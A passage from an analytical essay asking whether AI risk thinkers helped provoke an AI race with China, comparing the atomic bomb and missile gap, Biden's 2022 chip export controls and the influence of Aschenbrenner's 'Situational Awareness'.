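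The physicists' prophecy did not fulfil itself in Merton's sense either, because the German bomb they feared never existed. The race that followed was with the Soviet Union, a wartime ally whose spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. It tested its own bomb in August 1949. Soviet leaders were responding to an American project and then to an American weapon, so a warning about one country had contributed to a race with another. The weapon was also less decisive than the physicists had expected. The United States had a monopoly for four years and did not come to dominate the Soviet Union.

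Belfield's other case, the "missile gap", is closer to what the critics have in mind. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this mistaken belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, did not join the pension scheme because he doubted he would live to draw it. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, while the Americans had about forty.

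Belfield thinks that without the false alarm, the American build-up would have come about five years later, when the Soviet Union was starting its own. That sequence is consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he does not show that the American build-up caused the Soviet one. As with the bomb, better information came too late to matter much, and the United States did not slow down when the gap turned out not to exist.

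A reader named Stefan objected that Belfield had concentrated on cases that suited his argument. Governments also underestimate their rivals, as when American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield replied that he had not meant to show which error was more common, only to give people who might one day back a sprint to AGI a reason to check first. He was an AI risk thinker writing for his peers, a year before the charge against them became common. He thought the most likely repetition was an American project that they supported out of fear of a Chinese one.

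### The campaign for international control

By the summer of 1945, some of the physicists who had helped create the atomic bomb were trying to restrain it. The Nation (2025) describes a last, unsuccessful effort by scientists at the University of Chicago to prevent its use. Seventy scientists signed Szilard's petition, which warned that if rival powers held such weapons without any control, cities everywhere would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". Secretary of State James Byrnes kept the petition from reaching President Truman.

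After Hiroshima, the scientists argued publicly that there was no defence against the bomb, that other countries would soon have it, and that only international control could prevent an arms race. Many politicians agreed, and some people wanted a world government. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control the dangerous parts of the atomic industry and inspect the rest. The Americans would give up their bombs only when the system was working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first. By the end of the year the talks had effectively failed.

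Belfield blames both governments. He cites work by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe on the Americans' lack of interest, and by the historian John Lewis Gaddis on Stalin's paranoia and distrust. Matthew Rendall, a scholar of international relations, similarly writes in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* that Truman was "only half persuaded" and that Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

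The campaigning scientists had hoped that fear of the bomb would lead people to accept limits on their own country. But the same fear could just as easily convince people that their country needed more bombs than its enemy. The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that many Americans came to this view, and that the scientists' deliberate use of fear helped prepare the public to support nuclear superiority once hope of an agreement had faded. That is a smaller influence than starting a race, since the United States already had the bomb and was falling out with Moscow for other reasons.

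Officials could also get used to the danger. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* finds that policymakers in the same debates of the 1940s tended to "eternalize" the bomb, meaning that they came to see it as something humanity could live with indefinitely. It argues that they did so because removing the threat would have meant changing the system of sovereign states in which they worked.

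### Protecting the nation or protecting everyone

The political scientist Nathan Sears developed a general theory of failures like this one. In his dissertation, summarised in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he examined why governments so rarely take extraordinary action against threats to all of humanity. He used "macrosecuritisation" to mean securitisation on behalf of humankind instead of a single country. His three main cases were the international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the treaty against biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014.

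Sears found that the outcome depended on whether the great powers agreed. Agreement was possible when their leaders saw the technology itself as the threat, but when they saw it mainly as something a rival might use against them, they put national power first. He named three conditions that influence which view prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the people pressing each view have at home, and what political leaders believe about the threat.

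If Sears is right, AI risk thinkers who present superintelligence as a danger from China are undermining those who present it as a danger to everybody. But his theory does not settle how much the presentation matters by itself. Hostility between two countries can both lead their officials to talk about national security and cause an agreement to fail, so the talk may be more a result of the rivalry than a cause of it.

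Some of the attempts Sears studied partly succeeded. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, a case in which no country could dominate its rivals by producing more of the harmful chemicals. Sears also counted the ban on biological weapons as a partial success, but Belfield (2023) doubts this in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute to him. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield thinks the limits on missile defences are a better example of cooperation.

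A commenter on Belfield's earlier essay mentions an even closer parallel to the charge against AI risk thinkers. Japan supposedly began its biological weapons programme because Westerners were writing about the dangers of germ warfare and the need to ban it, and the Japanese assumed that Western countries already had programmes. The commenter gives no source, but if the story is right, Western calls to ban germ warfare helped to start a biological weapons programme.

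*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) raises a different objection to Sears, which is that powerful states could present their own interests as those of humanity and use the emergency to justify extreme measures. The Soviet Union had some reason to see the Baruch Plan this way, because the plan would have required it to stop work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs.

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Rendall builds on Sears but focuses more on why countries keep dangerous technologies after the first race is over. In 1945 people did not agree on how great the threat was. By the time they did, armies, alliances and budgets had formed around the bomb, and getting rid of it had become difficult and expensive. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer but far more destructive. People alive today get most of the benefit, while much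 of the risk falls on later generations, so each generation has a reason to leave the problem to the next.

Rendall thinks AI could follow the same path if the danger in any one year looks small and every advance is profitable. A government could behave like this without believing in a decisive advantage, if it found AI too useful to give up.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The history of the bomb shows that a few experts can persuade a government to act on a claim about a weapon that does not yet exist, even when they know very little about the enemy. But Frisch and Peierls wrote in a country already at war with Germany, and their memorandum went to officials in secret. AI risk thinkers have mostly published their warnings, in peacetime, so a government's rivals can read them too.

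An even bigger difference is who would pay. Only a government would have paid for an atomic bomb, so building one required persuading a government. AI is a commercial product, and private investors would have funded much of its development even if nobody had ever mentioned superintelligence. Warnings could still have changed how fast AI advanced or what governments did with it, but the physicists' role in creating the bomb is poor evidence that they did.

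The advice also often differed. Frisch and Peierls wanted Britain to build the weapon as a deterrent, and AI risk thinkers who want the United States to stay ahead of China make a similar argument. Those who doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence have more in common with the campaigners of 1945 and 1946. Governments accepted what those campaigners said about the weapon's power but not their calls for restraint.

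It may also be harder to discover that an AI race is imaginary. American intelligence could disprove the missile gap by counting missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI cannot be counted so easily and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. But companies sell many of their models to the public, so foreign governments can learn more about them than the United States meant to reveal about the Manhattan Project.

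*Notes on Dark Sun*, a LessWrong post about Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, suggests that the hydrogen bomb is a better comparison for AI than the atomic bomb. By then physicists already had a powerful new technology and were scaling it up, computing power was a bottleneck, secrets were leaking, and the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would gain an advantage. The scientists' role also differed, because in 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists strongly opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The government overruled them, and Belfield notes that they kept working on it.

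## Chip controls and AGI in the Biden administration

Unlike Frisch and Peierls, who wrote to a government that did not employ them, people with close ties to AI risk thinkers worked in Joe Biden's White House. In October 2022 the administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips, and the article in *Jacobin* traced the decision to these people. American officials already saw China as a rival in AI by then, so the case depends on what these people added.

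### Rivalry with China before ChatGPT

China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, and DigiChina published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), within two weeks. The plan's goal of making China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 caught foreign attention. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, and that officials were only beginning to organise behind them.

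Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. In a sponsored article for *The Atlantic*, the contractor Booz Allen and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the race as at least as important as the space race. In January 2018, for reasons that went well beyond AI, the Pentagon declared that competition with other great powers, chiefly China and Russia, had replaced terrorism as its main concern.

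*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October 2022 rule, lists some earlier American restrictions on Chinese supercomputing. In February 2015, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to four Chinese organisations because it believed their supercomputers were helping with nuclear weapons work. It added five more in June 2019, citing very fast supercomputers and links to the military, and another seven in April 2021. Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Biden had therefore all tried to keep American technology out of Chinese supercomputers before the broader October 2022 controls.

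Congress had meanwhile set up a commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to study what AI meant for national security. In testimony on its final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2021) described its members as technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals. One of them, Jason Matheny, was an AI risk thinker by any definition. He had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

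According to Transformer, the commission wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and wanted tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* reported that the commission aimed to keep American chipmaking two generations ahead of China's. The commissioners also warned against cutting technological ties with China across the board, because American universities and companies could lose scarce talent. Their *Final Report Executive Summary* borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity, "a field of fields", for AI. Electricity transformed every industrial country, but no country ruled the others because it had electricity first. The commissioners evidently expected AI to matter enormously, but that does not mean they expected it to give one country a decisive advantage.

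At the commission's summit in July 2021, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said Americans had wrongly assumed that the internet would spread democracy, while China set out to make it work for autocracy (Sullivan, 2021, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said they had also taken their lead in hardware for granted, including the 35% of the world's chipmaking capacity that the United States had in 1990. The idea of a race with China was thus already familiar at the top of the government sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

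### The official reasons for the controls

AI companies train their models on large numbers of specialised chips, and only a few firms can build the machines that make such chips. The October 2022 rule restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anyone selling China a chip above a certain performance, or a computer containing one, needed an American licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse. This also applied to some foreign chips whose makers relied on American technology. Americans needed a licence even to help a Chinese factory produce advanced chips.

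The Carnegie Endowment (2022) considered the rule the most substantial step the United States had yet taken to undermine Chinese technology. It also saw the rule as an attempt to end a long argument in Washington about whether to damage China's capabilities immediately or preserve American leverage for later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the chip controls with concerns that had been familiar to defence officials for thirty years. It said China was using supercomputers and AI to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. It also said that China's nuclear arsenal was growing quickly, and that exporters could not tell where a chip would end up because China deliberately mixed civilian and military research. The Bureau's statement of reasons mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, but not AGI.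 The passage that *Jacobin* compared to a CSET paper covers weapons design and surveillance, so the resemblance is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

The official reasons for the rule may be incomplete, because lawyers draft such rules to fit the powers that Congress has granted. In 2022, an official who privately worried about superintelligence would have had good reason to write about missiles instead. Officials have more freedom in speeches. Three weeks before the rule came out, Sullivan (2022) announced the policy change behind it in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips.

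A government that believed in a decisive advantage would want that, but Sullivan did not mention AGI either. He listed AI alongside microelectronics and quantum computing, and treated biotechnology and clean energy as equally important. He did say that after the invasion of Ukraine, American controls had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. To him, this proved that export controls could wear down an enemy as well as protect American secrets.

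A week before the rule, Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, explained how the administration chose its targets. In the event's transcript, Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he said it made no sense to restrict something China could copy overnight or buy from another country, and that chipmaking machines were a good target because they were so hard to reproduce. He included AI applications in his list of important computing technologies only "to some degree".

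William Reinsch, a trade specialist, thought the new policy followed from the Russian experience. In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, he noted that he had predicted the policy several weeks earlier, and complained that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American companies. Someone outside the government could apparently predict and explain the controls without any theory about AGI.

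### The group inside the White House

The people behind the policy thought about AI more than the official reasons suggest. Matheny, the founding director of CSET, had urged Congress in September 2020 to work with allies to control chipmaking equipment. Under Biden, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024), he held three White House posts at once and made sure the administration understood what new technology meant for national security. He left to run RAND in mid-2022, a few months before the rule appeared. Saif Khan, who had written repeatedly at CSET in favour of chip controls, recommended them to the Senate in March 2021 and joined the National Security Council the next month. Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber security, had also come from CSET.

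Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, paid for much of this network. It focuses on global catastrophes, including those that AI might cause. Transformer, whose main funder is also Open Philanthropy, reports that the foundation supported CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks. These grants gave people who took advanced AI seriously a way into government. Not everyone who took the money necessarily shared the foundation's fears or its views on China.

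Buchanan has given the most useful account of what the group did. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he named Chhabra, Khan, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself as the small group that arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power was important. Their conviction came from the "scaling laws" that Dario Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2020, which showed that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. If that continued, a country without the best chips would fall behind however much data or talent it had. Buchanan had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that Americans should worry about computing power instead of data.

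Few senior officials cared about AI in 2021, when they had the pandemic, Afghanistan and then Ukraine to deal with. Buchanan says Sullivan nevertheless "gave us a lot of rope". It still took until the autumn of 2022 to get the other departments to agree. At one meeting, somebody told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory, but this was practice. Sullivan said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he had created a new directorate for technology and national security, and that staff assigned to long-term work would bang on his door so that he did not forget matters like chip controls.

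Critics give much the same account but draw a different lesson from it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the controls to believers in "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the chips it runs on. There is little doubt, then, that people from institutions with AI risk funding told the White House that computing power determines who leads in AI, and that the national security adviser heard this. It is much less clear whether they also said that the leader would dominate the world.

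Buchanan denies that the controls depended on any such belief. He said they "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies" because the same chips help with nuclear weapons and codebreaking. He called the controls "robustly good", meaning good whatever one expects from AI. Even if the controls didn't need AGI as a justification, officials could still have had it in mind as an additional reason.

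Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, a commentary on later moves to loosen the controls, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence being close, and that otherwise they needlessly shut American firms out of the world's largest chip market. The commentary assumed that AI progress had plateaued, which later events have not supported, but its claim about what strict controls depend on is still reasonable. Nuclear weapons and codebreaking would justify some limits on chip sales, but the more powerful a government expects AI to become, the more trade it should be willing to give up. Buchanan describes his own position at the time as "always maximalist", which is hard to justify by concerns about nuclear weapons alone.

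There is one piece of evidence that AGI came up in the White House in 2022, the year of the controls. The Verge's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that Sullivan organised an exercise that year in which officials from different departments worked through how an AI arms race with China might go. The possibilities included trade wars, real wars and perhaps the arrival of AGI. The results are classified, so nobody outside knows how seriously the participants took the possibility of AGI or whether it affected the rule.

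Transformer goes further and says that fear of AGI, and of permanent dominance by whoever built it first, partly drove Biden's policy of containment. This is doubtful for the original controls, because by Transformer's own account the leading officials became increasingly worried about AGI after ChatGPT came out, a month after those controls. Its evidence for the earlier period is mainly where the officials had worked.

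### Were the policy staff hawks?

People close to the AI risk movement have argued about this. Habryka described his account of hawkish effective altruists in Washington as rumour, but he thought the chip controls were a clear example of what he meant because he saw their main purpose as beating China at AI. He also considered them a natural step towards the congressional commission's later call for a Manhattan Project.

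Dicentra replied that CSET's staff had generally tried to prevent escalation, and had corrected exaggerated views of Chinese AI partly because they thought false fears were making an arms race more likely. Dicentra accepted that the export controls were harder to classify. Some of the same people had supported them, and one attraction was that they held China back without bringing the United States closer to AGI. Another participant was grateful to Helen Toner of CSET for her writing against hawkishness towards China, but had recently heard very hawkish opinions at an AI security conference in Las Vegas from people worried about extinction.

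These accounts are compatible, since a researcher can believe that China is behind and also want to keep it behind. The finding that Chinese AI was weaker than officials feared made the controls more attractive, because the controls work best on a country that cannot yet make advanced chips itself.

Dicentra's distinction between slowing a rival and speeding up oneself also has some merit. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a long lead can take more precautions than one with a rival close behind. But the distinction matters less to the country being slowed. Chinese leaders who lost access to the best chips had a reason to build their own whether or not the Americans sped up, as the security dilemma predicts. People who supported the controls to gain time for safety could therefore have made a race more likely without wanting one.

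### Whether the decision would have been different

Some chip controls would probably have come without the CSET group. As TIME points out, Biden intensified a policy that began in Trump's first term. Schmidt's commission had also recommended equipment restrictions, with considerable support from industry figures and security officials. Sullivan did not need advice to see China as the main rival. He says he believed from the beginning that competition with China was a defining feature of modern geopolitics.

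The group seems to have had more influence on what the controls covered and when they came. The commission had asked for tighter controls on the machines that make chips, but the 2022 rule also cut off the chips that companies use to train large AI models. Restricting those chips makes most sense to someone who believes the scaling laws. The administration acted before ChatGPT brought AI wide press coverage, when, according to Buchanan, most of the government was thinking about other things. Buchanan is describing his own achievement and may exaggerate it, but Sullivan's account of staff banging on his door supports him.

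It is harder to say why the government abandoned the old "couple of generations" rule. The commission had still recommended a two-generation lead in 2021, so the government changed its mind over the next eighteen months. Buchanan's group, which wanted the largest possible lead, and the invasion of Ukraine probably both contributed. The invasion fell in the same period, and Sullivan publicly gave it as his reason for thinking that controls could do more than before.

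The administration could have used its legal powers to ban nearly all sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including sales by Dutch and Japanese companies, but it chose to negotiate with those countries instead. ChinaTalk's interviewer, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that exports of such equipment to China doubled after the controls. The government also took another couple of years to restrict high-bandwidth memory, a component that advanced AI chips need. Buchanan would have liked to do all this sooner.

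Sullivan attributes the caution to the risk of retaliation. Before imposing the controls, he and his staff considered whether China might respond by cutting off rare earths, metals that American manufacturers rely on China to process. They settled on a "small yard, high fence", with strict limits on a few technologies and normal trade in the rest. This is sensible policy for a government that sees AI as one important part of a long rivalry. A government that expected the first superintelligence to settle the rivalry for good would presumably have taken bigger risks to keep China from developing it.

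The evidence indicates that people from the AI risk movement's institutions did influence the controls, though only Matheny's background in existential risk is well documented. Buchanan says he was working on cyber operations when he became curious about AI in 2014 or 2015. These officials sharpened a policy towards China that two earlier administrations had begun. The belief they demonstrably contributed was about computing power, and it has so far proved correct, so it does not fit Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

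### AGI as a reason for policy after 2022

Belief in near-term AGI reached the White House after ChatGPT. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in American policy circles: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. There is good evidence that officials held the first belief. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* reports that Buchanan, by then a senior adviser on AI, thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade and was trying to persuade anyone who would listen. The evidence that officials held the third belief comes mostly from a single article.

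Three days before Biden left office, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described two journalists' background conversations with his senior officials. The journalists wrote that every move had been "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch", and added, "Nothing else matters, they basically said." Both quotations are the journalists' paraphrases of what the unnamed officials told them. Transformer quotes the passage, without the word "basically", as evidence of a strategy built around reaching AGI first.

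The journalists also wrote in the same article that there "won't be one winner in this AI race". They expected both the United States and China to have very advanced AI, and each to soon match the other's advances through its own research or by hacking and spying, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. That prediction is inconsistent with either country gaining a decisive advantage. The article is strong evidence that Biden's officials thought in terms of a race with China, but weak evidence that they expected the winner to gain such an advantage.

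Sullivan told Axios on the record that the coming years could be "dramatically negative". The dangers he listed were lethal weapons in many more hands, lost jobs and a flood of misinformation. "I personally am not an AI doomer," he added. He had evidently absorbed the claim that AI would be extremely powerful, but in these remarks he did not mention loss of control, the AI risk thinkers' main reason for worrying about that power.

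Buchanan's interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, reveals more about how officials' beliefs about AGI related to their actions. Klein was frustrated that officials described perhaps the most transformative technology in history as two or three years away but had so little to suggest. Buchanan answered that one could see a trend clearly without having a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028, and that the administration had been laying a foundation for its successors. Of the administration's actions so far, he singled out the chip controls, which bought time.

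People who expected AGI within a few years were still mainly recommending chip controls they had adopted in 2022 and justified on other grounds. Their expectation gave the controls a new and more urgent purpose but, as far as Buchanan's account goes, did not produce a very different policy. One reader of an excerpt posted on LessWrong concluded that the government "hasn't a clue", because officials who really understood what AI companies said they were building would have nationalised or banned it at once. Officials who are unsure about a forecast can have good reasons to wait, but the reader was right to check whether their policies matched what they said they expected.

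The memorandum on AI and national security that Biden signed in October 2024 is a partial exception. Sullivan launched it in a speech at the National Defense University, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and thanked intelligence and Pentagon colleagues for their work on it. Buchanan, who also worked on it, told ChinaTalk that the drafters wanted agencies to recognise a "paradigm shift within AI". Defence and intelligence officials often replied that they had used AI for decades. He wanted them to use the newest commercial models for secret missions soon after their release.

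Buchanan feared that the United States would repeat the history of the tank. Britain and France invented it in the First World War, but Germany worked out how to use it and swept across Europe in the Second. He distinguishes three competitions: to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to adopt them for national security. He thinks America could win the first and still fall behind. Chhabra, speaking for Anthropic, which also supports export controls, draws similar distinctions in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. Buchanan still describes a race, but he does not promise that the first to reach AGI will win it. He said he would never advise a country to stake its whole future on superintelligence, or to give up its lead in AI.

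If belief in AGI changed any decision about China, it was most likely the "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025. A week before Trump returned to office, the Biden administration proposed requiring licences to sell advanced chips to most of the world. Programmable Mutter's *America’s Plan to Control Global AI* describes the rule's aims as keeping the most advanced AI away from China and letting most other countries continue to buy some chips. In CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Gregory Allen, who directs the think tank's AI centre, called the rule the administration's biggest step on AI and geopolitics since the 2022 controls.

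Regulating chip sales to friendly countries hurts trade and goodwill, and a government would accept that more readily if it expected AI to become very powerful very soon. Smuggling was also a more ordinary reason for the rule. TIME reports that smugglers had brought thousands of restricted chips into China, and that a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek suggested that developers there were using them. A government that only wanted its existing rules to work would also have tried to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took full effect.

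Ideas about AGI and China could also travel through RAND, which Matheny heads. Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" credits a RAND draft with an "entente strategy", in which democracies build powerful AI quickly, deny rivals the chips to keep up, and then offer them a share of the benefits in return for political concessions. This is much closer to seeking a decisive advantage than anything Sullivan or Buchanan said about the controls. Here an institution with AI risk funding supplied an argument for winning the race, although the person who took it up was the head of an AI company rather than a government official.

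### What the same officials did for restraint

Biden's officials also acted on warnings about what AI might do in American hands. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The next month his administration announced an AI Safety Institute to study and test such models. Buchanan was involved in this work too. His host at a CSIS (2024) event introduced him as the leader of many of the administration's AI initiatives, from the office of the White House chief of staff. He estimated that the government hired more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024 to build its AI expertise.

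These measures burdened American companies much less than the chip controls burdened Chinese ones. Klein told Buchanan that the administration had done very little to hold the technology back and had asked companies only to share safety data. Buchanan did not dispute this, and described the AI Safety Institute as something for the next administration to build on. Trump took office and revoked the executive order on his first day.

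The administration's most direct attempt at restraint with China came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had announced a plan to let a machine make that decision, so the agreement required little change from either, and it did not limit how powerful an AI they could build. But it shows that officials who saw AI as a contest with China could also recognize a danger to both countries.

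In the invented example with two states, fear of losing control could prevent a race because it made racing look dangerous. Biden's officials seem to have accepted that AI was dangerous but still thought falling behind China was the greater risk. In his last days in office, Sullivan told Axios that Trump should try to agree a global framework for AI with Xi, much as earlier governments had done for nuclear weapons. In the same interview, he said he wanted Washington to work with AI companies to protect America's early lead.

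## The essay "Situational Awareness" and the call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. Biden's officials talked about a race with China, but those who spoke on the record did not make that prediction. Five months after the essay, a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and some people in the AI risk movement concluded that the essay had helped bring this about. Critics cite this case more often than any other.

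### The argument for an American lead

Aschenbrenner begins with trends in computing. He compares OpenAI's GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4, released four years later, to a clever high-school pupil. The computing power used to train models and the efficiency of their algorithms were each roughly tripling every year, for a combined annual increase of about tenfold. He adds further gains from turning chatbots into agents that can work on their own, and concludes that another jump of the same size, to AGI, is "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

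The next step is automated research, in which companies could set hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI to work on improving AI. Aschenbrenner thinks they might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and go quickly from AGI to superintelligence.

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's lead of twenty or thirty years in military technology was in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could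 sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If AI improved fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be sufficient.

The lead Aschenbrenner describes is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power apply to it. One forum reader who found much of the essay plausible pointed out that a mouse-sized drone cannot carry much of a battery. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science, but thinks the leader would not need anything miraculous.

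Aschenbrenner thought the best Chinese models were only about as good as those of second-tier American companies, and he did not say that China was already racing. But he argued that it could catch up quickly "if and when" the Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI. Huawei's chips were only two or three times worse value than Nvidia's, and in ten years China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. China could steal the algorithms from American companies, whose security he considered hopeless, so better security was one of his most urgent demands.

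Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for safety reasons. He argues that two nearly tied countries would rush through the most dangerous period without checking that their systems were under control. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead, for instance by spending six months on safety work. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point with their race model. Aschenbrenner thanks Carl Shulman, among others, for "formative discussions", though this doesn't mean Shulman agreed with the essay.

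The last step in Aschenbrenner's plan is a deal with China. Once it was clear that the United States would win the race, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. He calls the hope of an earlier treaty "fanciful" because either country could secretly break it and a lead of months might be decisive.

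Aschenbrenner's plan is weakest before the deal, when China would have the reason to attack that Katzke and Futerman describe. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, but he would offer the deal only once the outcome was clear, which may be too late to prevent one. After the deal, nobody could hold the United States to its promise. He rejects a treaty because countries would be too tempted to break it, but his plan depends on a dominant United States resisting much the same temptation.

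### Whether Aschenbrenner speaks for AI risk thinkers

Aschenbrenner was about 23 when he published the essay. He had worked at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre close to effective altruism, and had helped run the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At OpenAI he belonged to the Superalignment team, which worked on making AI systems follow human intentions even when they are much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak of documents about AI safety, according to *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college. He then launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

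When the commission published its recommendation, one effective altruist wrote online of having "spent all day crying about this". The writer thought the movement's carelessness had contributed, and that the background work predated Aschenbrenner. Another user asked whether "we" had made him write his chapter on China the way he did. The first replied that Aschenbrenner would probably not have written the essay without the movement's ideas and the mentorship of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, whom Aschenbrenner thanks. A third user objected that Aschenbrenner's mentors had surely not hoped for an arms race, and that by the same logic one could blame the whole physics profession of the 1930s for the atomic bomb.

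A less sympathetic commenter said that the movement had always told people superintelligence was close and immensely powerful, so it had no right to be shocked when somebody ignored the warnings and decided to build it first. Someone replied, "Should I lie to people?" and pointed out that a large part of the movement had opposed talking publicly about AI's power because it might lead someone to do this.

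Aschenbrenner was an AI risk thinker by the broad definition. He had worked on preventing loss of control, devoted a chapter of the essay to it, and wrote that failure "could easily be catastrophic". He did not speak for the others, many of whom thought the essay reckless. One reader, who agreed with much of the analysis, believed that ten years earlier the movement would have withdrawn Aschenbrenner's invitations to speak at its conferences. He also now had a fund that stood to gain if investors took AGI seriously.

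The essay's success is little evidence of the movement's influence in general, because powerful people have an obvious interest in a document about power. Another forum user noticed that the essay went viral while a painstaking project to compare the moral importance of different animals did not.

### Readers in and around government

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) put the essay at 50,000 words over 165 pages and summarized it in ten points for its readers, many of whom work in politics. The best-known endorsement came from Ivanka Trump, who called it "an excellent and important read". One forum user speculated that her endorsement mattered more than anything the commission did, given how much weight her father places on personal loyalty. She held no office at the time.

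The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, credits the essay with making decisive strategic advantage a background assumption of much work on AI policy. Pimpale also says the essay was widely read in government, but names only one reader, Ivanka Trump. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* says that in 2025 only "a handful of individuals" across all three branches of government understood what was going on, and that almost nobody took the companies seriously when they said they meant to build superintelligence. The AI Futures Project wanted officials to pay more attention, so it may have overstated the problem. Still, its account is hard to reconcile with the idea that the essay had already persuaded the government.

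Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, discusses the essay in Hyperdimensional's *questions unasked and unanswered*. He leans against using nuclear weapons or the Manhattan Project as a model for AGI, because making a handful of bombs has little in common with building a general-purpose technology. He allows that Aschenbrenner's comparison works better for the high cost of the infrastructure.

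Military writers seem to have been more receptive. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the AGI race, while warning that the winner would still face existential risks. Aschenbrenner also uses the phrase "Free World", but it was common during the Cold War, so the article may not have taken it from him. An article in Small Wars Journal mentions his essay by name and calls its predictions about timing "remarkably accurate" so far. These articles suggest that the essay's ideas have an audience among military writers, but they don't show that a government has acted on them.

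### The commission's recommendation

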